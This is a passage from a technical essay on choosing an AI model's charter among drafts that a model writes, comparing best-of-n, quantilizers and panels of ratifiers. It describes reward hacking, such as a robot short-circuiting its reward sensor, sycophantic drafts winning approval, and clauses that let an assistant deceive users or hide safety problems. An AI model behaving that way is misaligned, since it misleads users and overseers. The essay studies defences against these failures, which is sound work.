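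The time needed for review limits how large an n such a group can justify. With 200 reviewed drafts, the estimate for n = 16 depends mainly on the panel's top 20, which would supply the winner 83% of the time. The estimate for n = 148 depends almost entirely on the top two. To make the estimate for n = 148 as reliable as the one for n = 16, the group would have to review about 1,800 drafts, which would take some 21,600 hours at a dozen hours each. The group could reduce that time by reviewing all the top-ranked drafts and only a sample of the rest, with suitable weights. But a developer who compares hundreds of drafts will usually have no evidence that doing so helps.

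Expert critics can more reliably answer the narrower question of what is wrong with a draft. A lawyer can find clauses that conflict, and an engineer can spot a promise that the assistant will not keep. Neither has special authority on whether honesty should come before comfort, so their verdicts should not be treated as measures of overall merit. Their lists of defects are still useful for choosing n, the number of drafts to compare. A developer can plot the share of winning drafts with a serious defect against n. A rising share would be a clear sign to stop increasing n. A flat share would be weaker evidence for continuing, because experts may miss the same omissions as everyone else. Critics can also notice trouble when users do not, as some of OpenAI's testers did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

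People's later judgement has one advantage over both, because they can form it after living with the result. A developer could give different groups of users assistants that follow different drafts, then ask them some weeks later whether they would still choose theirs. This is too slow to trace a whole curve, but it can compare two points on it, the panel's favourite of 16 and a draft picked at random from the same batch. One such pair would prove little, because a random draft will sometimes be better by luck. If the favourites from a dozen or more batches did no better than the random drafts, the panel's choices would be adding no lasting benefit. The test's weakness is that people get used to what they have, and may go on enjoying flattery for as long as it continues. Users should therefore see the strongest objections and the rejected draft before they answer.

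None of these methods is good enough to justify a large n by itself. Because their errors differ, a result supported by slow deliberation, expert criticism and later reconsideration deserves more confidence than one supported by a single method. If the methods give different values of n, the smallest is the prudent choice, since stopping early gives up only part of the gain. A developer with no calibration might reasonably compare between 3 and 16 drafts, staying closer to 3 if the panel skims or if the model's training has already selected for approval.

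A calibration done with one model, prompt and panel may not hold for another, so changing any of them is a reason to repeat it. The developer should also fix n before seeing the panel's ratings, because the drafts from every batch count towards the total.

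## Drawing at random from the well-rated drafts

Best-of-n always picks the draft the panel ranks highest, however carefully a developer sets n. If the model ever writes a charter that appeals to its readers but commits the assistant to something harmful, that charter will probably rank at the top. Armstrong's answer to marketing worlds was to pick at random among acceptable worlds. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formalized a similar idea.

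Taylor's rule, the quantilizer, ranks everything in the base distribution by score and draws at random from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer for charters would draw from the most popular tenth of what the model might write. Within that tenth, the ranking no longer matters, and a draft that the model writes twice as often is twice as likely to be chosen. At q = 1, the rule draws from all possible drafts without favouring popular ones. As q nears zero, the rule comes closer to always choosing the most popular draft the model could write. MIRI's *New paper*, which introduces the idea, describes a quantilizer based on likely human actions as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

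### The limit on expected harm

Let D(x) be the probability that the model writes draft x, and Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer picks it. The drafts in the top fraction q share all the probability between them, so each becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. For every draft, then,

Q(x) ≤ D(x) / q

Now let C(x) be any cost that is never negative, such as the harm a charter would do. Multiplying both sides by C(x) and adding up over all drafts gives

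expected cost under Q ≤ (expected cost under D) / q

With q = 0.1, the chosen charter's expected harm is at most ten times that of a charter taken without selection. This bound holds even if the panel's ratings are worthless, because it does not use them.

Taylor proved that no other rule can improve on the guarantee of at most ten times the usual harm with the same information. The theorem assumes that the developer knows the average harm under the base distribution but not which drafts cause it. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the draft whose probability the rule raises by the largest factor, so the expected harm grows by that factor. A developer who caps the factor at ten gets the highest average approval by using the 0.1-quantilizer, which makes the most popular drafts ten times as likely until the probabilities add up to one. If a rule might choose something the model would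 never write, there is no limit on the expected harm.

The guarantee relies on the assumption that hidden effects are never beneficial, as Carey showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (2019). But a panel can also overlook virtues, such as candour. Suppose 90% of drafts have an overlooked virtue worth one unit, and the other 10% have an overlooked harm worth nine, so the average hidden effect is zero. If the harmful tenth is also the highest-rated tenth, a 0.1-quantilizer loses nine units. In general, overlooked virtues worth up to c weaken the guarantee by c(1 − q)/q.

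If there is no limit to how good or how harmful a draft can be, only an unselected draft carries any guarantee. If only harm has a limit, the best guarantee comes from either the top-scoring draft or an unselected one, never from a random draw among the well-rated drafts. Charters seem closer to the case that suits quantilizers, where benefit is limited and harm is not, because one page of commitments can be only so good, while a single clause could do a lot of damage. A developer should still estimate the harm separately, without letting virtues in other drafts offset it.

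### One hundred drafts and a lottery

A finite pool of drafts works almost as well as the full set of charters a model might write, which nobody can list. The staff generate 100 drafts, the panel rates them all, and the staff pick one of the top ten at random. If the model writes a certain kind of harmful draft with probability p, the pool contains 100p of them on average. Each has at most a one in ten chance of being picked, so the chance of picking a harmful draft is at most 10p, the same limit as for the ideal rule.

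A fair comparison between the 0.1-quantilizer and best-of-n gives both the same average approval rank. The winner of n drafts has an average rank of n/(n + 1), which is the 95th percentile when n is 19. The quantilizer's draw from the top tenth also averages the 95th percentile, or slightly less with a pool of 100. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is seductive, meaning harmful but more popular than any ordinary draft. Best-of-19 picks a seductive draft whenever there is one among the 19, which happens 1 − 0.999¹⁹ = 1.9% of the time. The 0.1-quantilizer picks one 0.001/0.1 = 1.0% of the time.

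| Rule | Average approval rank | Growth in any draft's probability, at most | Chance of a seductive draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, unselected | 50% | 1 time | 0.1% |
| Best-of-19 | 95.0% | 19 times | 1.9% |
| One of the top 2 of 20, by lot | 92.9% | 10 times | 1.0% |
| One of the top 10 of 100, by lot | 94.6% | 10 times | 1.0% |
| Best-of-100 | 99.0% | 100 times | 9.5% |

The lottery that matches the average rank of best-of-n has q = 2/(n + 1), so its growth limit is (n + 1)/2, roughly half of n. For a developer with no calibration, comparing 3 drafts corresponds to drawing from the top half, and comparing 16 corresponds to drawing from about the top eighth.

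Halving the risk is worthwhile, but the comparison slightly overstates the lottery's advantage because it matches the two methods by average rank, not average score. Best-of-19 sometimes returns a draft from the extreme top, so if scores follow a normal distribution, its winner averages 1.84 standard deviations above the mean, against 1.75 for a random draw from the top tenth. To match that average score, the lottery needs a q of about 1/12, which raises its chance of picking a seductive draft to 1.2%. It also requires the panel to rate 100 drafts instead of 19.

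The lottery selects harder than best-of-19 when measured by KL (2.30 nats versus 2.00). Khalaf and colleagues devised a rule, Best-of-Poisson, that comes very close to the best possible trade-off between average score and KL. But a rule that does well on that trade-off may still be poor at avoiding rare disasters, for which the growth limit is the better guide.

The choice of q matters more than the choice between a lottery and best-of-n. If scores are normally distributed, the top half of drafts averages 0.80 standard deviations above the mean, the top fifth 1.40, the top tenth 1.75 and the top hundredth 2.67. Narrowing the draw from the top tenth to the top hundredth raises the gain in approval by about half but makes the limit on harm ten times higher.

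*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example of how badly a small q can turn out. A model writes a good answer, with a true acceptability of 0.9, 49% of the time. It writes a fair answer (0.6) another 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) the remaining 2%. The reward model scores them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the bad answer ranks highest. The example is meant as a warning about training on such a reward, but we can also use its numbers to compare selection rules.

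| Rule | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|
| Unselected answer | 0.74 |
| Draw from the top half | 0.88 |
| Draw from the top tenth | 0.80 |
| Draw from the top twentieth | 0.70 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.84 |
| Best-of-19 | 0.74 |
| Always the top-scoring answer | 0.40 |

Best-of-n reaches at most 0.84, whatever the value of n, whereas a lottery can reach 0.88. But the lottery does worse than no selection once q falls below about 6%.

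Heavy-tailed errors in the score can cause problems with a small q, just as they do with a large n. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) finds that as the top fraction shrinks, the average true value within it can stop rising and even fall.

### The first acceptable draft

A developer can get the same protection without drawing lots. The staff set a minimum approval score in advance, then have the model write drafts one at a time. The panel rates each draft as it arrives, and the first to reach the minimum goes forward.

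This procedure is itself a quantilizer, with q equal to the share of drafts that would reach the minimum. An acceptable draft x wins on the first attempt with probability D(x), on the second with probability (1 − q)D(x), on the third with probability (1 − q)²D(x), and so on. Adding these up gives

D(x) × [1 + (1 − q) + (1 − q)² + …] = D(x) / q

which is the probability that the quantilizer gives it. The randomness comes from the order in which the model happens to write the drafts.

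With q = 0.1, the panel rates ten drafts on average instead of 100, though about 1% of the time the first 43 drafts all fail.

The staff have to set the minimum before they see any of the eligible drafts, and stop at the first draft that meets it. If they write 19 drafts and then place the minimum just below their favourite, they are choosing the best of 19 again. The staff also can't tell q from a minimum such as 5.5 out of seven. If only one draft in 1,000 would reach it, the growth limit is 1,000. To avoid this, they can have the panel rate a trial batch of 100 drafts, set the minimum at the tenth-highest score and discard the batch. If a long run of drafts then fails, they should report that rather than choose the best of the failures, which would be another form of best-of-n.

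People may also rate a charter differently when they see it alone than next to others, so the panel should see the drafts in the trial batch one at a time too.

### Tests in simple worlds

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies agents whose reward signal is wrong in a few places. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then registers the maximum reward. The paper's quantilizer also uses a fixed minimum. It explores everywhere, picks at random from all the places where the observed reward meets that minimum, and stays in the place it picked.

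They proved that this works if corrupt places are rare and good ones are plentiful, which requires, for instance, that at least half of all places offer at least half the maximum reward. If at most 0.1% of places are corrupt, a well-chosen minimum limits the loss to about 6% of the maximum reward. Under the same conditions, an agent that maximizes the observed reward can lose nearly everything. A more careful agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one can also lose nearly everything, because it has no way to learn which places are corrupt.

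The longer version of *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also describes a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, a few good tiles were worth 0.9, and empty tiles were worth 0.1. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps, and the paper reports the true rewards for different numbers of good tiles. The Q-learning agent used a standard method that seeks the highest observed reward, while the softmax agent chose at random but favoured actions that seemed more rewarding.

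| Agent | 1 good tile | 2 good tiles | 4 good tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, minimum 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, minimum 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, minimum 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

With two or four good tiles, the quantilizers did far better than the other agents, and their rewards were close to the average expected from an even draw, which is 0.72 for four good tiles and one corrupt one. With one good tile, the expected average is 0.45. Two of the three quantilizers fell well short of that, so they evidently did not draw evenly.

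Results also varied widely around the averages. With four good tiles the standard deviation was over 0.3, because most runs ended on a good tile and some on the corrupt one. A developer who ratifies one charter gets the result of a single run, which could be far from the average.

Carey's experiments were more demanding. Each of three standard simulated tasks had a proxy reward that differed from the real goal:

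- A car between two hills should reach the finish quickly, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right.
- A hopping robot should travel forward without falling, but the proxy rewarded it for leaning forward.
- In a pinball game the proxy was the score, which players can run up by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a trick the designer did not want.

People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 recorded attempts at the three tasks, and the quantilizers learned to imitate only the attempts with the highest proxy reward.

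In all three tasks, the quantilizers did better on the real goal than an agent trained to maximize the proxy. An agent that imitated all the attempts, the equivalent of sending out an unselected draft, was harder to beat. Only the quantilizer that imitated the top hundredth of attempts at the hopping task clearly beat it. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation, so the abstract's claim that quantilization outperformed the baselines is overstated. Taylor's guarantee applied only in pinball, which was not the task where quantilizers did best.

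Part of the trouble may have been a shortage of examples, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games. A charter lottery avoids that problem because the staff send out one of the winning drafts as written, so no model has to learn from them.

### Evidence from language models

Nobody appears to have published a test of Taylor's rule on text from a language model, although one would be easy to run. In the most similar recent experiment, Khattar and colleagues had robots draw among 75 candidate movements with probabilities weighted by score. The robots broke fewer safety constraints than when they always took the top-scoring movement. With the best settings, the share of runs with a violation fell from 7.8% to 5.2% when the verifier's simulated arm responded too weakly, and from 9.5% to 7.2% when it responded too strongly. The researchers call the improvement modest. When the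 scores had little effect on the draw, most of the benefit of selection was lost. Unlike a quantilizer, a weighted draw still favours the very top candidates.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies minimum scores to language models differently, maximizing one score while requiring others to reach set levels. The paper leaves whether this reduces overoptimization to future research. It may not, because the method still maximizes one score. A charter panel that required a minimum score for clarity and then chose the most popular draft would be just as vulnerable to a draft that was both clear and seductive.

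*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) argues that moderate optimization can be useful even when full optimization is disastrous. In its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a flawed objective causes a catastrophe unless the objective took an astronomical number of bits to specify. The same objective can improve on today's performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, which the paper calls Goldilocks' law. This supports choosing a middle value of q but does not help a developer find it.

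### When the ordinary drafts are the problem

A quantilizer's guarantee is relative to the base distribution, so a limit of ten times the usual harm is reassuring only if the usual harm is small. It may not be, because training may already have pushed the drafting model toward drafts that win approval. Suppose training made seductive drafts 50 times as common, raising them from one draft in 1,000 to one in 20. A random draw from the top tenth would then pick a seductive draft half the time, and best-of-19 would pick one 62% of the time. The random draw still helps, but neither rate is acceptable.

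If a tenth of all drafts are seductive, they fill the entire top tenth, and a 0.1-quantilizer always picks one. Best-of-19 is then slightly safer, picking a seductive draft 86% of the time, because sometimes none of its 19 drafts is seductive. The two rules are equally likely to pick a seductive draft when about 8% of drafts are seductive. MIRI likewise warns that quantilizers do badly when ordinary options tend to be either very good or very bad. Quantilizers also offer no protection against a proposer that is trying to get a bad charter adopted and can put the same clause in every draft.

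A developer who suspects such a problem should change the base distribution before selecting from it. One way is to write the drafts with a version of the model from before its approval training. These drafts will probably be rougher and more often confused, but the panel can screen out confusion much more easily than charm. Another way draws on Taylor's suggestion of weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. The pool could consist of drafts that imitate charters people have written, or include some of the originals. Human writers also flatter their readers, but they haven't been trained on millions of ratings.

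Reviewers have to read many drafts to establish that serious faults are rare. If they find none in 100 unselected drafts, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3%. At a 3% rate, a 0.1-quantilizer could pick a faulty draft 30% of the time. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000 with the same confidence, reviewers would have to find no faults in about 3,000 drafts. A second model could check that many for a known fault, such as a clause that allows the assistant to deceive its users, but not for a fault that nobody has thought of. The growth limit is therefore more useful for comparing procedures than for guaranteeing a particular level of safety.

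### Near-copies and repeated draws

If the model often falls back on one flattering template, the top ten drafts may all be versions of the same charter, and the lottery would only decide which version wins. Everitt and colleagues describe the same problem in their setting, where choosing at random among many courses of action is no safer than maximizing if they all collect their reward from one corrupt place. They solve it by making sure that the options in the draw get their rewards from different places. The staff could similarly group the top ten drafts by what they commit the assistant to, draw a group, and then draw a draft within it.

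However, drawing the group first favors any draft that is alone in its group. Suppose the top ten consists of nine near-copies of a sound charter and one misleadingly appealing outlier. An ordinary lottery picks the outlier 10% of the time, but drawing the group first picks it 50% of the time. The growth limit rises from 10 to 50.

The ordinary lottery already works well against a rare fault that appears in many versions. If seductive drafts make up one in 1,000 of the model's output, the chance of picking one is at most 1%, whether they share one wording or have hundreds. Near-copies are dangerous only when the fault is common, and improving the prompt is a safer fix for that than grouping drafts. Checking how many distinct positions the top ten contain is still worthwhile, because if all ten make the same commitments, the lottery only chooses between styles.

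The lottery should choose among complete charters rather than individual clauses. MIRI notes that quantilizers also behave poorly in repeated games, and a charter assembled clause by clause has the same weakness. Suppose two clauses are harmless separately but harmful together, and the model includes each in 1% of drafts, independently of the other. Both appear in one draft in 10,000, and a lottery among the top tenth of whole charters can raise the chance of selecting such a draft to at most one in 1,000. If the staff instead draw each clause from the top tenth of its own pool, each of the two could have a 10% chance of selection, and the harmful pair would be selected one time in 100.

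Staff should also draw only once. If they dislike the result and draw again, they are selecting by their own taste, with no record of it. They can prevent this by publishing a numbered list of the top ten drafts before the draw and announcing which public random number, such as a future national lottery result, will determine the choice.

### What the lottery gives up

Choosing a less popular draft does not in itself make the charter better. If the panel's ratings track merit even among the highest-rated drafts, the favourite is the best choice, and a lottery wastes some of the panel's work. In the normal model with equal spreads of merit and persuasiveness, picking the favourite of 100 drafts gains 1.77 in merit, while drawing at random from the top ten gains 1.22.

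The lottery gives up that 0.55 in merit to reduce the risk of picking a seductive draft. With one seductive draft in 1,000, it lowers the chance of picking one from 9.5% to 1.0%. This is worthwhile only if a seductive charter is worse than an ordinary winner by more than about 6.5 times the spread in merit. A clause that lets the assistant hide safety problems from its users could easily be that bad, but an ingratiating tone could not. Compared with best-of-19, the lottery gives up only about 0.08 in merit, but it lowers the chance only from 1.9% to 1.0%, so a seductive charter would have to be worse by about nine times the spread in merit for the lottery to be worthwhile.

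Ratifiers may object to a lottery even if they accept this arithmetic. A developer would be asking them to approve a charter while admitting that the panel preferred another one, which was eliminated at random. People accept lotteries for jury service and sometimes for school places, but those lotteries distribute a burden or a benefit among people with equal claims. A charter that more people prefer has a stronger claim than its rivals, unless there is reason to distrust the preference.

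The order within the top ten may mean little, which is part of the reason to draw at random. Suppose 300 people rate each draft, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Each average then has a margin of error of about 0.17 points either way, which could exceed many of the gaps between neighbouring drafts. This reason doesn't apply when the favourite is well ahead, but that is also when its lead is most likely to come from being seductive. The staff should then keep to the lottery, publish the favourite with its score, and ask someone outside the team to look for possible flaws in it.

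The first-acceptable-draft rule avoids most of the resentment because it never passes over a draft that people liked better. The model could presumably have written one, but nobody has read it. The rule is also easy to explain, since the staff set a standard and chose the first draft that met it. For a developer who can keep to a standard set in advance, it is probably the most practical form of quantilizer.

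## Ratifying with people who did not choose the draft

The staff choose by scores from a limited number of people, whether they take the panel's favourite, draw lots among the top ten or stop at the first acceptable draft. Some drafts score well only because they happened to reach generous readers, so a developer who quotes the winning score as evidence of public support will usually overstate that support.

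### Sixteen equally good drafts

Suppose half of all users would approve of each of 16 drafts. The staff show each draft to a different group of 100 people and record the percentage who approve, which gives each score a standard error of 5 points. The highest of the 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard errors too high, so the winner's curse makes a draft with 50% approval appear to have 58.8%.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the same thing happens whenever someone picks the option with the highest estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. The effect is smaller when the options really differ. In their example, there are three options, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. If the options are equally good, the winner's true value is on average 0.85 below its estimate. The gap shrinks to 0.54 if the true values are one unit apart, and to 0.07 if they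 are three units apart. (The original paper gave 0.22 for the middle case; Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007.) So if three drafts had true approval of 45%, 50% and 55%, and each estimate had a standard error of 5 points, the winner's approval would be overstated by about 2.7 points on average.

Their remedy is to shrink each score towards the mean before believing it:

corrected score = mean + λ × (score − mean), where λ = s² / (s² + 5²)

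Here s is the spread in true approval among the drafts. If the drafts are equally popular, s and λ are zero, and every corrected score equals the mean. If s is 5 points, λ is one half, and a winner that scored 62.5% gets a corrected score of about 56%. Staff can estimate s² by subtracting 25 from the variance of the 16 scores, but with so few scores the estimate is rough. If the true λ is 0.5, an estimate anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 would be unsurprising. If every draft had the same number of readers, shrinking the scores keeps them in the same order, so the same draft wins, though it may no longer look good enough to put to a vote.

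*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the curse in language models that rewrote their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and the best one replaced the current version if it scored higher on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points above its accuracy on 600 questions not used in the choice, and with 256 questions the gap fell to 1 to 5 points. These gaps built up over as many as 20 rounds with the same questions, so a single choice would produce smaller ones. Shrinkage removed most of the overstatement on average, but the corrected gains in individual settings were still off by −8.5 to +5.8 points, because shrinkage cannot remove an error that all the candidates share.

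### A limit for any way of choosing

Staff may not follow a rule as simple as taking the top score. They might glance at the results, set aside two drafts they find dull, and then pick from the rest. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a limit that covers all such methods:

average overstatement ≤ σ × √(2I)

σ is the standard error of each score, and I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of draft and the random errors in the scores. In other words, I measures how much the choice depends on luck. When 16 drafts are equally good and the top score wins, the choice depends on nothing else, so I is log 16, or 2.77 nats. The limit is then 5 × √5.55, or 11.8 points, compared with an actual overstatement of 8.8. If the staff draw at random from the top four, I falls to log 4, the limit to 8.3 points and the actual overstatement to 6.0.

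The formula also covers choices that staff might not think of as selection. Suppose the panel answers three questions about each draft: whether they approve of it, trust it and would recommend it. If the staff look at all the answers and then report the draft and question with the best result, they have chosen from 48 numbers instead of 16, and the limit rises to 13.9 points.

If the choice is independent of the errors, the mutual information I between them is zero, and so is the bias. Russo and Zou point out that an analyst can achieve this by splitting the data, using one part to choose and the other to estimate. For a charter, this means asking one group of people to choose the draft and a different group to evaluate it.

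### A second panel

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before drafting begins, the staff publish the number of drafts, the rule for choosing among them, the size of the ratifying panel and the share of votes a charter needs.
2. The scoring panel rates the drafts, and the staff apply the rule.
3. The staff draw the ratifiers at random from the same population, leaving out anyone who rated a draft.
4. The ratifiers vote once. If the charter gets too few votes, it fails.

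Suppose a charter needs 55% approval to pass, and all 16 drafts have true approval of 50%. If the scoring panel's figures decided ratification, an inadequate charter would pass 96% of the time, because at least one draft would reach 55% among its first 100 readers. With 100 new ratifiers, the winner passes 18% of the time, and with 1,000 it passes less than 0.1% of the time. The larger panel is also less likely to reject a good draft. A charter with true approval of 60% passes 87% of the time with 100 ratifiers and 99.9% of the time with 1,000.

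The decisions of very small panels depend a great deal on chance, even when the panels are independent. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) discusses two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which the machine learning conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two separate committees. About half of the papers that one committee accepted were not accepted by the other.

The staff have to set the threshold before the vote, because if they see a result of 53% first, they will be tempted to decide that 52% was enough. They need a threshold because a ranking always produces a winner, even when every draft is poor, whereas a threshold can reject them all. Arbuzov counts this as a drawback when an organization has ten places to fill and a weak year leaves some empty, but a developer with no good charter should not ratify one.

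A separate panel matters when a sample votes on everyone's behalf. A developer who puts the charter to a vote of millions of users hardly needs one, since the 1,600 people who rated drafts are too few to affect the result much.

Asking new people makes the reported approval more accurate but does not improve the charter. Hu and Tang found that scoring the original and final instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 points to 5.7. When they chose each new version with half of the questions and kept it only if it also won on the other half, results over whole runs were 1.6 points worse than with the simple rule, a difference small enough to be chance. Splitting a fixed number of people between scoring and ratifying likewise leaves fewer to find the best draft, so a developer should recruit the ratifiers in addition to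 the scoring panel.

### What both panels share

New ratifiers correct for luck in who read the drafts, but they may have the same weaknesses as the scoring panel. Suppose the values in the 16 drafts are still equally good, but the drafts now differ in wording, which shifts true approval with a standard deviation of 5 points. The winner then averages 62.5% with the scoring panel, and luck and persuasive wording each account for about half of the 12.5 points above the mean. The ratifiers give the winner about 56%, because they remove the luck but not the effect of the wording.

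| How the drafts differ | Winner's score, scoring panel | Winner's approval, ratifiers | Gain from merit | Gain from wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 58.8% | 50.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Wording only | 62.5% | 56.2% | 0 | 6.2 |
| Merit only | 62.5% | 56.2% | 6.2 | 0 |
| Merit and wording equally | 65.3% | 60.2% | 5.1 | 5.1 |

The votes are identical whether the drafts differ only in wording or only in merit, so the developer cannot use them to determine which it was. When only wording differs, a selected draft has about a 60% chance of passing a 55% threshold, compared with 17% for an unselected draft, even though its values are no better.

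A bigger scoring panel makes this worse. With 10,000 readers per draft instead of 100, luck nearly disappears and the panel identifies the most appealing wording more reliably, so the winner's gain from wording rises from 6.2 points to 8.8. Similarly, in Arbuzov's model of chatbot rankings that use AI judges, adding judges reduces the winner's overstatement only to a floor that depends on the tastes they share. Twelve judges whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

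Agreement between the panels also doesn't prove that they are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that the judges' scores alone are not enough to identify an error they all share. Identifying one requires an outside reference, and for values there is no set of known correct answers to check against.

Ratifiers would ideally have different weaknesses from the scoring panel, but they must represent the same users or their approval carries no authority. A developer can draw both groups from the same population and have them review the draft under different conditions. If scoring-panel members skim a draft in five minutes, ratifiers could have an evening with it, a plain rewrite and a list of objections, perhaps presented by an opposing advocate. However, paying 1,000 people for an evening costs far more than paying them for five minutes, and any omission that careful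 readers miss will still get through.

### Telling ratifiers how many drafts there were

The simplest addition is one sentence on the ballot: "The developer chose this charter from 16 drafts." In theory, it can be surprisingly valuable. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) found in *Strategic Sample Selection* that a decision-maker can learn more or less from the best results in a large pool than from the same number of random results, depending on how the noise is distributed.

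To apply their model to charters, suppose a drafting model is equally likely to have sound or poor values, and all its drafts share them. A draft's appeal is 1 if the values are sound and 0 if they are poor, plus a random amount from its wording. Ratifiers see one draft and approve it if its appeal exceeds a cutoff chosen to minimize mistakes. The table shows how often they approve poor values or reject sound ones. The standard deviation of the wording effect is 1 in the normal and exponential cases and 1.28 in the Gumbel case, so the rows are not directly comparable.

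| Distribution of the wording effect | One unselected draft | Best of 16, ratifiers know | Best of 16, ratifiers assume it is unselected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31% | 17% | 50% |
| Gumbel | 32% | 32% | 50% |
| Exponential | 18% | 32% | 50% |

With normal noise, informed ratifiers do better with a selected draft than with a random one. The best of 16 drafts gets a boost of about 1.77 from its wording, and this varies by only 0.54 from one batch to another, so ratifiers can subtract it and judge the values more accurately. With exponential noise, the boost varies more than the wording of a single draft does, so selection makes the values harder to judge. With noise from a Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as the year's highest flood, selection neither helps nor hurts, because it shifts the distribution upwards without changing its shape.

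Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition under which a larger pool helps an informed decision-maker who sees a single selected result. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is below x. A larger pool always helps if log(−log F(x)) is concave in x, and always hurts if it is convex. With normal noise, the decision-maker approaches perfect information as the pool grows without limit.

If ratifiers see the best of 16 drafts but believe it is an ordinary first draft, they approve almost everything, and their vote is no better than a coin toss. Hiding only one alternative does no harm in the normal example, because the extra approvals of poor values exactly balance the extra approvals of sound ones.

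The proposer should also disclose the exact number of drafts. In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues show that uncertainty about the size of the pool tends to hurt the decision-maker, and always does in the Gumbel case. The same version describes a rat race among those who supply the evidence. If ratifiers expect selection, they will discount even a charter that was a first draft, so the proposer has a reason to write more drafts unless they can prove how many there were.

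These results make a good case for disclosure, because the appeal of a charter's wording is probably close to normally distributed. But the model assumes that the drafts share the same values, that appealing wording does no harm itself, and that ratifiers know the distribution well enough to correct for it. People often don't correct at all. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which some people corrected fully for selected information while many ignored whatever they had not seen. *Everyday econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2023) also reports strong evidence of this neglect in an investment game.

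In *Persuasion Bias in Science*, Degan, Li and Xie (2019) tested a model by Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen in a laboratory. People playing researchers could choose which evidence to collect, and others playing evaluators decided whether to approve the result. The researchers behaved much as the theory predicts, but the evaluators did not. In theory, being able to manipulate the evidence sometimes hurts researchers because evaluators become suspicious, but in the experiment it always helped them.

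The staff should therefore do the arithmetic for the ratifiers. They could state on the ballot that the best of 16 equally good drafts would score about 59% by luck alone, and that this one scored 62%. Disclosure can still fail if the reported number of drafts leaves out ones that staff discarded earlier, or if voters take "chosen from 1,000 drafts" as a mark of quality.

### Showing a random alternative

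Ratifiers don't need to do any arithmetic if they can see an ordinary draft. The staff could use a public lottery to pick one of the 15 losing drafts, print it beside the winner in the same format, and let people approve the winner, the alternative, both or neither. If the two drafts contain the same commitments in different words, readers can see that the panel chose on style. If the alternative contains an admission that is missing from the winner, they can ask why.

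Including an alternative draft doubles the reading, and some people will skim both. It can also make the winner look better than it deserves. A flattering charter may seem even warmer next to a plain one, and a muddled alternative would make almost any winner look wise. Drawing the alternative by lottery stops the proposer from picking a weak one, but the proposer could still fill the whole pool with weak drafts, so the other losing drafts should be public too. Drawing three alternatives would give a fairer picture but add even more reading.

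The difference in votes is hard to interpret because ratifiers would approve the winner about 7 points more often than the alternative whether the drafts differed only in wording, as in the example, or only in merit. A more useful test is to show half of the ratifiers the winner alone and the other half both drafts. If approval of the winner is lower among those who see both, part of its appeal depended on people not knowing what else was possible. The developer must announce beforehand which half's vote is binding.

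### Approval in every group

An average can hide a group that strongly objects. Suppose 80% of users are in a majority group with 65% approval of the charter, and the other 20% are in a minority group with only 15% approval. Overall approval is 55% and the charter passes, but a rule that requires approval in every major group would reject it.

The rule also gives some protection against persuasive wording, because phrases that appeal to one group may irritate another. Religious and secular users, for example, probably have fewer weaknesses in common than two random samples of the same population. But praising readers for their decency works on nearly everyone, and so does a promise vague enough for each group to interpret in its own way.

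The main drawback is that good charters fail more often. Suppose true approval is 60% in each of five groups, and the developer polls 200 people in each. The pooled vote of 1,000 people clears a 55% threshold 99.9% of the time, but all five groups clear it separately only 72% of the time, because one unlucky sample is enough to reject the charter. Arbuzov found a similar drawback in a simulation of job interviews. Hires were 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points less likely to succeed when each of three interviewers had a veto than when the employer averaged their scores, because a veto in effect relies on the lowest of three noisy scores.

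A developer can avoid most of this by polling about 800 people per group, or by setting a lower approval threshold for each group than for the whole sample. If the charter needs 55% approval overall but only 50% in each group, it passes 99% of the time with the same 1,000 people, and a group with true approval of 40% still blocks it almost every time.

The staff should not use group scores to choose among the drafts unless the scoring panel is much larger. With 100 readers per draft in five equal groups, each group's score comes from 20 people and has a standard error of about 11 points. If the staff picked the draft whose lowest group score was highest, the choice would depend more on luck than on broad support.

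Even with large samples, a veto for every group favours charters that cover little. Any clause on when the assistant should discuss abortion will displease somebody, and the easiest way to satisfy five groups is to leave it out. A group content with the assistant's present conduct can also block any change. To limit both problems, the ballot should state what will happen if the charter fails, and before anyone rates the drafts, the staff should reject those that leave listed questions unanswered.

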